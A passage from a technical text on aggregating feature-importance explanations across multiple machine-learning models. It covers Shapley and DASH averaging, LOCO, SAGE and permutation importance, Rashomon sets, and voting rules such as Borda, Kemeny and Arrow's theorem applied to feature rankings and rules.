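Suppose the members' outputs are 0.84A + 0.16B and 0.16A + 0.84B. Their average is 0.5A + 0.5B, so a tie between A and B is the correct explanation of the average model. If the outcome is 0.5A + 0.5B plus noise, each member's squared error exceeds the average model's by 0.34² × 2(1 − r), or 0.023, so the average model predicts better than any member.

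Averaging importance scores stops working when members give the same feature opposite signs, because the simple form of DASH averages absolute values. Suppose the members are 1.2A − 0.2B + 0.6C and −0.2A + 1.2B + 0.6C, where C is independent of A and B and all three have the same variance. The averaged scores for A, B and C are in the proportions 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, so A and B rank above C. But in the average model, 0.5A + 0.5B + 0.6C, C ranks first.

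The DASH scores are also incoherent here if the class contains only linear models. Suppose the average model is the true relationship. Each member then has an excess error of 0.098. A linear model with weights of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 has an excess error of 0.152, and reversing any of the signs increases it. A tolerance just large enough to include the members therefore excludes every model in the class with these scores.

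Caraker and colleagues avoid this problem in their longer procedure, which averages the signed Shapley values for each case before measuring their size. This gives the correct importance for the average model, provided every member uses the same background sample. The two papers call both calculations DASH, so a reader of a DASH ranking needs to know which one produced it.

### Grouping models before averaging

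Another option is to group the models by their explanations and average within each group. In the example with r = 0.9, this gives two reports, (0.84, 0.16) and (0.16, 0.84). Both accurately describe trained models, and together they show that a model relies mainly on A or mainly on B. They don't show which report fits the system that produced the data.

The number of possible groups doubles with each separate correlated pair, because a model can favor either feature. Ten pairs give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups, far more than the number of models people would usually train. It is then more practical to group the models separately for each pair, although this doesn't show which features are favored together across pairs.

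*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) applies grouping to neural networks that have a probability distribution over their weights, so each draw from the distribution gives a slightly different network. The method clusters the explanations from many draws for a single input and reports the average explanation of each cluster. For one image of clothing, the explanations fell into seven main clusters.

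*Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) applies the same idea to a network that detects faults in electrical signals. The researchers sampled 500 explanations for one signal and sorted them into five clusters. Every sampled network classified the signal correctly. In the tightest cluster, the explanations concentrated on the part of the signal containing the disturbance, and in the others they shifted gradually away from it. Averaging all 500 would have mixed the good explanations with the poor ones.

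The gradual drift also shows a weakness of grouping. K-means, the clustering method used there, returns as many clusters as the analyst requests, even if the explanations vary continuously. The average of each cluster is then accurate for models near its centre, but the boundaries between clusters are arbitrary. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) therefore first checks whether the explanations from repeated training form one group, split into distinct types, or change continuously with some training setting. It repeats the analysis on different splits of the data to see whether the same structure reappears.

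Boosted models may not form two clear groups either. If each model strongly favoured whichever feature split first, the difference between two equally useful features' scores would cluster around two opposite values. In the tumour data, the researchers tested the differences across 50 models for each of 435 pairs of features. For 412 pairs they found no clear departure from a normal distribution, which has a single peak. A test on 50 models would usually detect two well-separated clusters. For pairs whose average difference is close to zero, this suggests that many of the models score the two features almost equally, so a tie describes them better than the worked example implies. A plot of the differences for each pair would show whether to report one average or two.

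Zuin and Veloso (2025), in *A 6 or a 9?*, trained many models on random subsets of the features, kept the accurate ones, and grouped them by their Shapley values. They then picked representative models with contrasting explanations from different groups and combined their predictions by voting. Repeated runs produced similar representatives and similar ensembles, which suggests that the groups were reproducible. Each representative is a real model, so its explanation is correct for at least that model, but the method was designed to improve predictions on changed data and doesn't combine the explanations.

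### Disagreement between types of model

Some groups are known in advance, because analysts often compare different types of model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, made 93,510 comparisons on 24 data sets between models that gave the same predictions. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the models' Shapley values was below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, while tree-based and linear models agreed much less with each other.

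One cause is that linear models cannot represent interactions. If income depends on education multiplied by experience, a tree-based model can learn that education matters more for experienced workers, but in a linear model the Shapley value of education is the same whatever the person's experience. Thackshanaramana argues that when the true relationship contains an interaction, this disagreement persists no matter how much data is collected.

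The comparison required the models to agree only on a yes-or-no prediction. Two models that give probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both predict "yes", but their Shapley values must add up to very different totals. Some of the disagreement in Shapley values may therefore come from differences in the models' outputs. Surrogates that closely match a system's numerical outputs would have a smaller range of possible disagreement.

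Models of the same type can also disagree, as the boosted models of tumour data show. In the same data, *The Attribution Impossibility* reports that the order of 87% of feature pairs was unstable across neural networks, compared with 37% across boosted models. Most of the networks' instability came from differences between the trained networks, since only 11% of pairs were unstable when the researchers explained one fixed network 20 times with different background samples.

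Averaging explanations across types of model can still be coherent. The average of a linear model and a boosted model is a valid predictor under squared error, and the mean of their Shapley values explains it if both are computed the same way. But that average is neither a linear model nor a boosted one, so the mean is incoherent if the class admits only linear models or only trees.

The averaged attributions in *Beyond single-model XAI* do not meet this condition, because the nearest-neighbour model, the random forest and the neural network are each explained with a different technique. For the nearest-neighbour model, a feature's score depends on how much farther the case is, on that feature, from similar cases of the other class than from similar cases of its own. For the forest, the score sums a measure of how mixed the classes were at each split the case passed through. The network's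 scores come from DeepLIFT, which traces the difference between an output and a reference output back to the inputs.

The forest's scores and the network's DeepLIFT scores mean different things even when their signs agree. If all the trees in the forest vote for the same class, the forest's formula cannot give any feature a negative score, but DeepLIFT can give negative scores to features that count against the prediction. The forest's and network's scores may therefore differ in sign because of the formulas, and averaging them would hide the fact that a feature lowered the network's output.

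When one model predicts a different class from the other two, the procedure reverses the signs of its attributions before averaging. All three explanations then measure evidence for the majority's class, but the reader no longer sees that the models' predictions differed. The models also differed in accuracy. On a credit data set, the nearest-neighbour model classified 75.5% of its training cases correctly and the network 85.5%, so a strict tolerance would have excluded one of them before averaging.

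The researchers removed highly correlated features before training, so their experiments don't show how the average behaves when several models divide importance between such features. They judged the averaged explanation mainly by its stability under small changes to the input, but an average of three explanations can be stable without describing any model. Using Shapley values with one background sample for all three models would at least make the mean a correct explanation of their average output.

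## Averaging importance scores or explaining the average model: a protein study and its benchmarks

For Shapley values of single predictions, averaging the members' explanations gives the same result as explaining their average model. But scientists often want to know how much accuracy a model loses without a given feature. These scores depend on the loss function, so the two procedures usually give different answers. In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) compared the two procedures in theory, in simulations and on predicting body mass index from blood proteins. They recommend explaining the average model.

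### Importance as lost accuracy

Four scores are common:

- LOCO (leave one covariate out): train a second model without the feature and measure how much the error rises.
- Permutation importance: keep the trained model, shuffle the feature's values among the rows, and measure how much the error rises.
- Conditional importance: do the same, but replace each value with a random one that fits the other features in its row.
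- SAGE: apply the Shapley calculation to accuracy instead of a prediction. Here v(S) is how much the error falls when the model knows only the features in S, compared with knowing none.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced SAGE in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020).

The scores can differ for a single model. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, trained a random forest to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 features. Both LOCO and permutation importance ranked temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the records began among the top six features, but in a different order. One reason for such differences is that LOCO fits a second model without the feature, and that model can make up for the loss with related features, such as season for temperature. Permutation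 importance keeps the original model, which still uses the shuffled temperatures.

In the opening section's example of duplicated columns, model A outputs x1, model B outputs x2, and both match the outcome exactly. Shuffling x1 makes A predict the value from another row. If the columns have variance 1, A's expected squared error is then 2, the expected squared gap between two independent values. The same shuffle makes the average model wrong by only half as much, so its squared error is a quarter as large.

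| Permutation importance | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 2 |
| Mean of the two scores | 1 | 1 |
| Score of the average model | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The mean of the scores is incoherent if the class contains only linear models. Every linear model that fits these data perfectly has the form w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2 and scores of 2w² and 2(1 − w)², which cannot both be 1. The mean becomes coherent if the class also includes a model that outputs the larger of x1 and x2. That model fits perfectly and both its scores are exactly 1, but nobody would guess it from A and B.

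Under LOCO, both columns score 0 in every case because either can replace the other. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues object to LOCO for this reason in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023).

### The error in an estimated importance

Paillard and colleagues define a feature's true importance by the best possible predictor, the one with the lowest expected loss. A trained model's excess error is the amount by which its expected loss is higher than that. If E is the excess error of the model with all the features and E₋ⱼ that of the model trained without feature j, then

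estimated LOCO − true LOCO = E₋ⱼ − E + test noise

where the test noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of cases n grows. For example, suppose the lowest possible error is 1.0 with the feature and 1.2 without it, so its true importance is 0.2. If the trained models have errors of 1.3 and 1.6, the estimate is 0.3. It is too high by 0.1, the difference between the excess errors of 0.4 and 0.3.

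Earlier theory treated the excess error as negligible, which requires a model's predictions to approach the best predictor's faster than n^(−1/4). Paillard and colleagues argue that flexible models often learn more slowly than that. They cite rates for neural networks slower than n^(−1/(d+2)), where d is the number of features, although hidden structure in the data can speed up learning. With 20 features, even at a rate of n^(−1/22), ten times as much data would reduce the error by only about 10%. When learning is this slow, the excess error dominates the error in the importance score.

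Averaging the scores of ten models reduces the noise but does not change the typical excess error. Averaging the models' outputs before computing scores reduces the excess error, as Jensen's inequality guarantees for any convex loss.

### How much the average model helps

Under squared error, a model's excess error is its squared bias plus its variance. The bias is the systematic part of the error, which stays the same however often one retrains, and the variance is the part that changes from one training run to the next. Averaging the outputs of B models leaves the bias alone. If the outputs of any two models have correlation r, averaging multiplies the variance by r + (1 − r)/B. Paillard and colleagues conclude that, apart from test noise,

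error of the average model's LOCO = (r + (1 − r)/B) × error of the mean LOCO

With B = 10 and r = 0.5, the factor is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, so explaining the average model removes 45% of the leading error. Using 100 models would only lower the factor to 0.505, but ten models with a correlation of 0.2 would lower it to 0.28. Making the models more different therefore helps more than adding models. (The last line of the paper's proof misprints the factor as 1 + (1 − r)/B.)

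The formula holds only if the squared bias is the same with and without the feature, because averaging shrinks only the variance. The example below drops that assumption and uses ten models with r = 0.5.

| | Squared bias | Variance of one model | Excess error of one model | Excess error of the average model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the feature | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.150 |
| Without the feature | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.265 |
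| Error in the LOCO score | | | 0.16 | 0.115 |

The average model still gives the better estimate, but the factor is 0.72 instead of 0.55. In other cases, the mean of the single models' scores can be the better estimate. If the squared biases were 0.14 with the feature and 0.04 without it, the difference in bias would cancel the difference in variance for single models, so the mean of their scores would be exactly right, while the average model's score would be too low by 0.045. This can happen because an importance score is a difference between two errors, and reducing both errors does not always bring their difference closer to its true value.

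For SAGE, the error has the same form, summed over all subsets of features, so Paillard and colleagues expect the average model to help there too.

### Why conditional and permutation importance hardly change

Conditional and permutation importance use the same model to compute the error on the real rows and on the altered rows. According to Paillard and colleagues, the excess error then appears in both and cancels, leaving a term linear in the model's error.

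For conditional importance, one can see this directly. Let f be the model, x a real row, x′ the same row with the feature redrawn, and y the outcome. Expanding the squares gives

E[(y − f(x′))²] − E[(y − f(x))²] = 2E[y·(f(x) − f(x′))]

because redrawn rows follow the same distribution as real ones, so f² has the same average on both. The right-hand side is linear in f. Under squared error, the mean of the members' scores is therefore the average model's score, apart from sampling noise and any error in how the analyst redraws the values.

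The same holds for permutation importance when the features are independent, since shuffled rows then resemble real ones. It does not hold for correlated features. With the duplicated columns, for example, the two procedures gave 1 and 0.5. Paillard and colleagues exclude such cases for permutation importance by assuming that no combination of feature values is impossible or extremely rare. The features in their simulations were independent or had a correlation of 0.3, so the small differences they found may not extend to strongly correlated features.

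### Benchmarks

The simulations used three standard test functions with 20 features each. In one of them, the outcome is

10 sin(πx₀x₁) + 20(x₂ − 0.5)² + 10x₃ + 5x₄

and the other 15 features do nothing. The researchers added as much noise as there was signal. They trained neural networks with three hidden layers and decision trees of unlimited depth, and combined either models trained on different resamples of the data or models that differed only in their random choices during training. For the true importance of each feature, they used its estimated value at 100,000 cases.

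Over 100 repetitions, the average model's LOCO and SAGE scores were closer to the truth than the mean of the members' scores, and they generally separated relevant features from irrelevant ones better. The mean of the scores sometimes varied less between data sets, but its large bias more than offset this advantage. The gap between the procedures was wider when the models came from resampled data than when they came from random choices in training, as one would expect if resampling makes the models less alike.

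The advantage for LOCO persisted with 100 features and with TabICL, a large pretrained model for tables. With TabICL, though, both procedures identified the relevant features almost perfectly. The difference was negligible for conditional importance. For permutation importance, the average model predicted much better than its members, but its importance scores were barely more accurate.

Paillard and colleagues also predicted breast cancer subtype from the activity of 50 genes in 572 patients. Ten of the genes were known drivers of the subtypes, and the researchers shuffled the values of the other 40 among the patients. Ranking genes by the LOCO scores of an average of ten models recovered the known drivers sooner than ranking them by the mean of the ten models' separate scores, for both neural networks and logistic regression. Shuffling also breaks any link between the 40 genes and the drivers,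 so the test did not include the harder case of an irrelevant gene that is correlated with a relevant one.

### The protein study

The largest application used the UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers. Paillard and colleagues predicted the body mass index of 46,382 participants from 2,922 proteins in their blood. They kept the 50 proteins with the strongest individual linear association with body mass index, which could exclude a protein that matters only in combination with others. They then trained ten boosted tree models, each on a different resample and with different settings.

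The average of the ten models reached an R² of 0.62, while the single models had a mean R² of 0.54. By the squared-error identity in the opening section, the difference of 0.08 measures the models' disagreement. The squared gap between a single model's prediction and the average prediction was, on average, 8% of the variance of body mass index.

Both procedures gave high LOCO scores to proteins with known links to obesity, including leptin, a hormone from fat tissue that regulates appetite. The average model also gave clear importance to IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins whose levels fall as insulin and fat mass rise. When the researchers averaged the members' scores instead, the error bars for these two proteins largely overlapped zero. The averaged SAGE scores also had larger error bars and showed lower importance for these proteins, particularly IGFBP-1.

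The true importance of each protein is unknown, so the evidence that the average model is right comes from existing biological knowledge. This is weaker than the evidence from the simulations, because the panel was chosen for its links to body mass index, and the researchers could have found a plausible reason for many of its proteins to matter.

The ten models were also not equally good, unlike those in a Rashomon set. Their learning rates, which control how strongly each new tree corrects the earlier ones, ranged from 0.01 to 1. A typical member's error was 0.46 of the variance, 21% higher than the average model's 0.38. The study therefore compares a good model with a mixture of weaker ones. Ten well-tuned models would probably make more similar predictions and give the average model a smaller advantage.

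Explaining the average model requires no more training than averaging importance scores. Both procedures need ten models trained on all 50 proteins and ten more for each protein left out, or 510 models for each split of the data. An analyst can use the same models to compute both sets of scores and check whether the choice of procedure matters.

### Keeping the spread of scores

Donnelly and colleagues want to keep the differences between good models visible instead of reducing them to one number. Their Rashomon Importance Distribution shows how often a feature reaches each level of importance among good models. To estimate it, they:

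1. resample the data with replacement;
2. find every model in the chosen class whose loss on the resample is within ε of the best;
3. compute the feature's importance in each of these models, and the share of models in which it is at most k;
4. average this share over many resamples, for every value of k.

Resampling matters because a Rashomon set can change greatly with small changes in the data. In a simulated problem with 124 cases, the number of good decision trees ranged from ten to more than ten thousand across 500 resamples. In one resample, the importance of feature X2 ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good trees, so some of them did not rely on it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good tree relied on it.

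In four simulations, the method and four of the others tested separated all the relevant features from the irrelevant ones. The method did better at predicting how large the importance would be. Its intervals, computed from one data set, contained the importance under the true process in 95% of cases on new data sets. Each of the alternatives missed almost every time for at least one feature.

Donnelly and colleagues applied the method to human cells infected with HIV, to find genes whose activity predicts a high level of the virus. The gene LINC00486, which earlier research had not connected with HIV, ranked highest, with a 78.4% probability that its importance was above zero. This figure is the share of good decision trees whose predictions benefited from the gene, averaged over resamples, and not the probability that the gene affects the virus. In 96.2% of the resamples, the range of the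 gene's importance across the good trees included zero, so a rule that required every good model to agree would almost never have reported the gene.

The method counts every tree equally. If the class has ten good trees that use gene A for every one that uses gene B, A gets a much larger share, even if the data support both genes equally. Donnelly and colleagues prove that the distribution approaches the true process's importance, but the proof assumes that models with losses similar to the true process's also have similar importances. They consider this assumption realistic for linear and additive models. The duplicated columns violate it, because every weighting of x1 and x2 fits perfectly while the permutation scores vary widely.

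Paillard and colleagues use their result to argue against averaging the scores of individual models, and name the Rashomon Importance Distribution as an example of that practice. The conflict is smaller than it appears, because they tested only the mean score of a set of models, not the distribution itself. Donnelly and colleagues' experiments also mainly used a permutation score, and Paillard and colleagues found hardly any benefit from explaining the average model with that type of score. Their objection applies to reporting the mean of many LOCO or SAGE scores as an estimate of the truth, whereas the spread of scores shows how far good models can differ. Computing the distribution exactly requires a list of all the good models, which was possible for decision trees, linear models and generalized linear models when Donnelly and colleagues published.

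### Averaging attributions over ten accurate models

A separate experiment tested whether averaged attributions match the process that generated the data. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 papers, mostly in business research, that used SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42.5% of the papers treated explanations of a model as evidence about the real world. To find out how risky this is, they simulated 81 data sets with known formulas and compared the explanations with the formulas in two ways. The direction score measures whether a feature's attribution moves the same way as the true outcome when the feature changes. The strength score is the rank correlation between the importance rankings from the model and from the true formula.

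For each data set, they took the ten most accurate models they had trained, all within three percentage points of the best. For each test case, they averaged the ten models' attributions and compared the result with the best model's attributions.

They report the outcome inconsistently. According to the main text, averaging improved the direction score for SHAP. According to the appendix, it significantly lowered that score and significantly raised the strength score for LIME. According to both, averaging did not prevent the failures on some data sets. If the outputs share a scale, the averaged SHAP values are also the SHAP values of the average model, so the experiment is no evidence that explaining that model would have done better.

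Some of these failures were unavoidable. Wang and colleagues set the correlation between one pair of features to 0, 0.5 or 1, and in the 27 data sets where it is 1, the two columns are identical. They drew each column's effect at random between −1 and 1. If the identical columns have effects of 0.8 and −0.3, a model can learn only their sum, 0.5, from the data, and no way of combining models can recover the negative sign.

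The disagreement between the ten models was more informative than their mean. In one data set, the same feature ranked first of 20 in one model and eleventh in another. Across data sets, the more the models agreed on their importance rankings, the better those rankings matched the truth, with a correlation of 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. Agreement on predictions had almost no correlation with how well the rankings matched the truth (0.09 and 0.02). Researchers who report only the averaged attributions therefore leave out a useful warning that those attributions may be wrong.

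### What carries over to surrogates

*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes importance scores that describe one trained model, the training procedure, or the data-generating process. Paillard and colleagues estimate importance for the data-generating process. For surrogates, the network takes the place of that process, so the average surrogate generally gives a better estimate of how much harder the network's output would be to predict without a feature.

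That is not the same as whether the network uses the feature. If a network uses only x1, and x2 is a copy of x1, LOCO gives both a score of 0. SAGE can make the opposite mistake and give importance to an unused feature. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, found this in a simulation of two features with a correlation of 0.6 and an outcome that depends only on the first. In the version of SAGE that fills in unknown features from the known ones, the second feature explains 0.6² = 36% of the outcome on its own and adds nothing once the first is known, so its score is the average of the two contributions, or 18% of the total. A perfect average of surrogates would give the same 18% to a feature that the network ignores.

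Permutation importance does describe what a particular model uses, and anyone who can run the network can compute it without surrogates. Ewald and colleagues give an example that shows the difference between describing a model and describing the data. A model outputs x1 − x2, where the two columns are identical and have variance 1, and the outcome is unrelated to both. On real data the model always outputs 0, and its squared error is 1. Shuffling x1 raises the error to 3, so x1 has an importance of 2. This is false as a claim about the data, because x1 is unrelated to the outcome, but it fairly describes the model, which uses x1.

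Averaging also helps less when the surrogates are simple and data are plentiful. An analyst who can query the network can generate as many training cases as needed. Ten linear surrogates trained on large samples from the same inputs would be almost identical, so r and the factor r + (1 − r)/B would both be close to 1. The remaining error would come from the network not being linear, and averaging cannot reduce it. Paillard and colleagues' simulations did not cover this situation, because their models could reproduce the true function almost perfectly given enough noise-free data.

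The average model can also lose the interpretability that made the surrogates useful. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024) notes that people can generally interpret a single decision tree but find an ensemble of trees harder. If each surrogate is a tree that reaches its answer after four yes-or-no questions, it has 16 possible endings. Following one prediction through the average of ten such trees means checking 40 questions. Rewriting the average as a single tree could require as many as 16¹⁰ endings, about a trillion.

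This problem affects linear surrogates less, because their average is also linear. But if ten linear surrogates each use five features and no two share any, their average uses 50.

The average model's importance scores would not describe a single readable tree published beside them. The tree might split only on A while the scores give equal credit to A and B. Fitting a new tree to the average model's outputs has the same problem, since the new tree can also use only one of A and B at each split. If the reader needs to follow how a model reaches its output, the analyst can show one tree with its own scores and the range of each score across the other trees. The average model's scores are more useful when the reader only wants to know which features carry information about the output.

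## Majority votes on feature rankings and on rules

When explanations are feature rankings or if-then rules, people often combine them by majority vote. Even if each model's explanation is consistent, the vote can produce a result that contradicts itself, which no model can have as its explanation. The usual remedies are to add a rule for resolving the contradiction or to report just one model's explanation.

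### Three rankings that form a cycle

Suppose three input columns a, b and c are equal in every row, and the system outputs six times their common value. The three linear surrogates below all reproduce this output perfectly.

| | Weight of a | Weight of b | Weight of c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | a, b, c |
| Surrogate 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | b, c, a |
| Surrogate 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | c, a, b |
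| Average model | 2 | 2 | 2 | three-way tie |

Surrogates 1 and 3 rank a above b, surrogates 1 and 2 rank b above c, and surrogates 2 and 3 rank c above a. Each of these orderings has a two-to-one majority, but no single ranking can satisfy all three. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem for elections in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with the same three rankings.

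Cycles are most likely among interchangeable features, whose order in each surrogate is close to random. If all six orders of three features are equally likely, a majority vote of three surrogates produces a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%. Ten such features contain 120 groups of three, of which about seven would form cycles on average.

The average model cannot produce a cycle, because it ranks features by their average weights. Its ranking can differ from the majority's, because a vote counts which of two weights is larger but not by how much. Suppose only features a and b matter, two surrogates give them weights of 3 and 2, and a third gives them weights of 0 and 5. The majority ranks a above b, but the average weights are 2 and 3, so the average model ranks b first.

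### Borda counts and Kemeny's rule

Two older voting rules always return a ranking, though sometimes with ties. The Borda count gives a feature one point for every feature below it in each ranking. A feature in place r among n features gets n − r points from a ranking, so ordering features by Borda count is the same as ordering them by mean rank. In the cycle, each feature gets 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 points, so all three tie.

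Kemeny's rule selects the feature ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the surrogates' rankings. For every possible ranking, it counts the pairs of features that each surrogate orders the other way, then adds these counts across surrogates.

| Candidate ranking | Disagreements with surrogate 1 | With surrogate 2 | With surrogate 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
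| b, c, a | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| c, a, b | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| a, c, b | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| b, a, c | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| c, b, a | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Under Kemeny's rule, the three rankings the surrogates produced are equally good and better than any other, so something else has to break the tie. A program that breaks it by column order would report only a, b, c, and the reader would see no sign that two other rankings fit equally well.

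Borda and Kemeny can also produce different rankings when there is no cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters, who could equally be surrogates ranking four features.

| Number of surrogates | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Feature C beats each of the others in pairwise votes, though it beats B by only 11 to 10. The majority order is C, B, D, A. Kemeny's rule returns that order, because siding with the majority on every pair gives the fewest disagreements. The Borda counts are 44 for B, 38 for C, 24 for A and 20 for D, so Borda puts B first. All 21 surrogates rank B above D, and the Borda count reflects the size of that margin. None of the 21 surrogates ranks the features in Borda's order of B, C, A, D.

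According to the encyclopedia, the dispute between the two approaches is unsettled for elections. For surrogates, the analyst can at least check whether some valid model has the winning ranking, since neither rule does so.

### What Arrow's theorem implies for features

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any voting rule avoids such trouble. Applied to surrogates that rank features, his conditions are:

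- The rule accepts any combination of rankings.
- It always returns a ranking, possibly with ties.
- If every surrogate ranks one feature above another, so does the result.
- The order of two features in the result depends only on how the surrogates order those two.
- There is no surrogate whose order always prevails, whatever the others' rankings.

Arrow proved that with more than two features, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting fails the second, as the cycle shows, and always reporting surrogate 1's ranking fails the last.

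The Borda count, which orders features by mean rank, violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the order of two features should depend only on how the surrogates order those two. Suppose one surrogate ranks four features A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B has the best mean rank, 1.33 against 1.67 for A. If retraining changes the first surrogate's ranking to A, C, D, B, all three surrogates still order A and B as before, but B's mean rank becomes 2, so A comes first. If the analyst then leaves C and D out of the report and ranks only A and B, B is first again. Anyone who publishes mean ranks should therefore fix the list of features before seeing the results.

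Arrow's theorem covers only rules that work from rankings. Arrow excluded strengths of preference because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen later showed that numerical strengths do not remove the impossibility unless they are comparable between people. Shapley values from several surrogates of one system are comparable, because they are all in the units of the system's output. Ordering the features by their signed mean meets all five conditions, restated for numbers. Ordering them by the absolute value of that mean can break the third condition, because attributions of +2 and −2 cancel.

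Another way to avoid the problem is to use grades. For each surrogate, the analyst could label a feature "strong", "moderate" or "negligible" using fixed thresholds for its share of the output, then report the feature's median grade across surrogates. The labels must mean the same thing for every surrogate, and the fixed thresholds ensure this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Arrow's theorem, median grades meet the restated conditions when the number of voters is odd.

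The second condition can also be dropped, so that the result may leave some pairs unordered. By a theorem of Allan Gibbard, there must then be a group of surrogates whose members can each veto any comparison. A rule that treats all surrogates alike must give every surrogate this veto, so it can order a pair only when all of them agree, as in the consensus order.

A threshold below unanimity also prevents cycles, but it may leave some pairs of features unranked. With m features, the rule keeps only the comparisons that hold in more than (m − 1)/m of the surrogates' rankings. A cycle has at most m comparisons, and each fails in fewer than 1/m of the rankings, so at least one ranking would have to contain the whole cycle, which is impossible. For three features the threshold is two thirds, so the rule drops every comparison in the cycle above, since each holds in exactly two thirds of the rankings.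 For 20 features the threshold is 95%.

Some sets of surrogates never produce cycles. Suppose the features are one sensor's readings from one, two and three days ago, and each surrogate relies most on one of them and less on readings further from it in time on either side. Such rankings are called single-peaked, and Duncan Black proved in 1948 that pairwise majority voting over an odd number of them always gives a ranking. Its top feature is the top feature of the middle surrogate when the surrogates are ordered by their top features. In the cycle above, every feature comes last in one of the rankings, which cannot happen with single-peaked rankings of three features.

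### When a vote finds a better ranking

Voting can improve on individual rankings if they are noisy copies of one correct ranking. A standard model of this noise gives each ranking a probability proportional to

exp(−γ d)

where d is its distance from the correct ranking and γ sets how fast the probability falls. If d counts pairwise disagreements, Kemeny's rule returns the most probable correct ranking. For the cycle, the three surrogates' own rankings are equally probable, so the data contain no information about which is right.

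In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (ESANN 2026), Xu, Anguita and colleagues tested how much this assumption matters. They explained image classifiers with ten attribution methods, turned each explanation into a ranking of image patches, and combined the rankings with four voting rules, including Borda and Kemeny. They combined either all ten rankings or only the top few, choosing the smallest number whose distances from the combined ranking fitted the noise model. They then masked the 20 highest-ranked patches and measured how badly the classifier performed.

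| Fidelity score on ImageNet photographs (lower is better) | All ten rankings | Filtered rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Kemeny | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Schulze | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 | 0.30 |

The best single explanation scored 0.34, so voting over all ten rankings did no better than choosing the best one, but voting over the filtered rankings did better. On a score that tracks changes in the classifier's predictions, where lower is also better, the filtered votes did worse, at 0.37 to 0.43 compared with 0.34 for the best single explanation. On images of skin conditions, the filtered votes were better than the best single explanation on both scores.

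Xu and colleagues credit the noise model for the improvement, but part of it may come from discarding weak explanations, since they kept only the top ones. In another experiment, they trained models on separate portions of the data so that the rankings were closer to independent, and this made no meaningful difference.

Their ten rankings all explained one classifier, so one correct ranking may exist. Equally faithful surrogates often differ for reasons other than noise. If some use column A and others use its duplicate B, their rankings gather around two centres, so the noise model is wrong for them and a vote picks the larger group's ranking. The masking test also applies to surrogates, because an analyst who can run the imitated system can mask the top features of a combined ranking and see how much the system's output changes.

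### A vote that contradicts the rule

Votes on rules can fail in the same way. Suppose a factory system rejects a part only if both P (the part is too thin) and Q (its surface is too rough) are true. The analyst has a record of the system's decisions but doesn't know its limits for thickness and roughness, and three surrogates set different limits. The table shows how each surrogate classifies a part 4.5 mm thick with a roughness of 2.5 micrometres.

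| | Too thin below | Too rough above | P | Q | Reject? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate 1 | 5.0 mm | 2.0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Surrogate 2 | 5.0 mm | 3.0 | yes | no | no |
| Surrogate 3 | 4.0 mm | 2.0 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | | | yes | yes | no |

The majority finds the part too thin and too rough, and accepts it. Every surrogate follows the rule, but the combined explanation breaks it.

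List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed it in courts, where one majority of three judges may find that a contract was valid, another that the defendant breached it, and another that the defendant is not liable. With three conditions, majority votes on the conditions can even contradict a unanimous verdict. If a system rejects a part only when P, Q and R all hold, and each of three surrogates affirms a different two of them, the majority affirms all three conditions, which implies rejection, while every surrogate accepts the part.

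The cycle of rankings has the same structure. The statements "a is above b" and "b is above c" together imply "a is above c". All three are true in surrogate 1's ranking. In the rankings of surrogates 2 and 3, the third is false and only one of the first two is true, a different one for each surrogate. A majority vote therefore accepts the first two statements and rejects the third.

### List and Pettit's theorem

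Majority voting is not the only rule with this fault. List and Pettit assume at least two voters, here surrogates, and a list of statements that includes P, Q, "P and Q" and its negation. Each surrogate's judgments are complete (it affirms every statement or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (it affirms whatever follows from the statements it affirms). They set three conditions on the method of combining the judgments:

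- Universal domain: the method accepts any combination of such judgments.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which surrogate holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the result for each statement depends only on the judgments about that statement, and in the same way for all statements.

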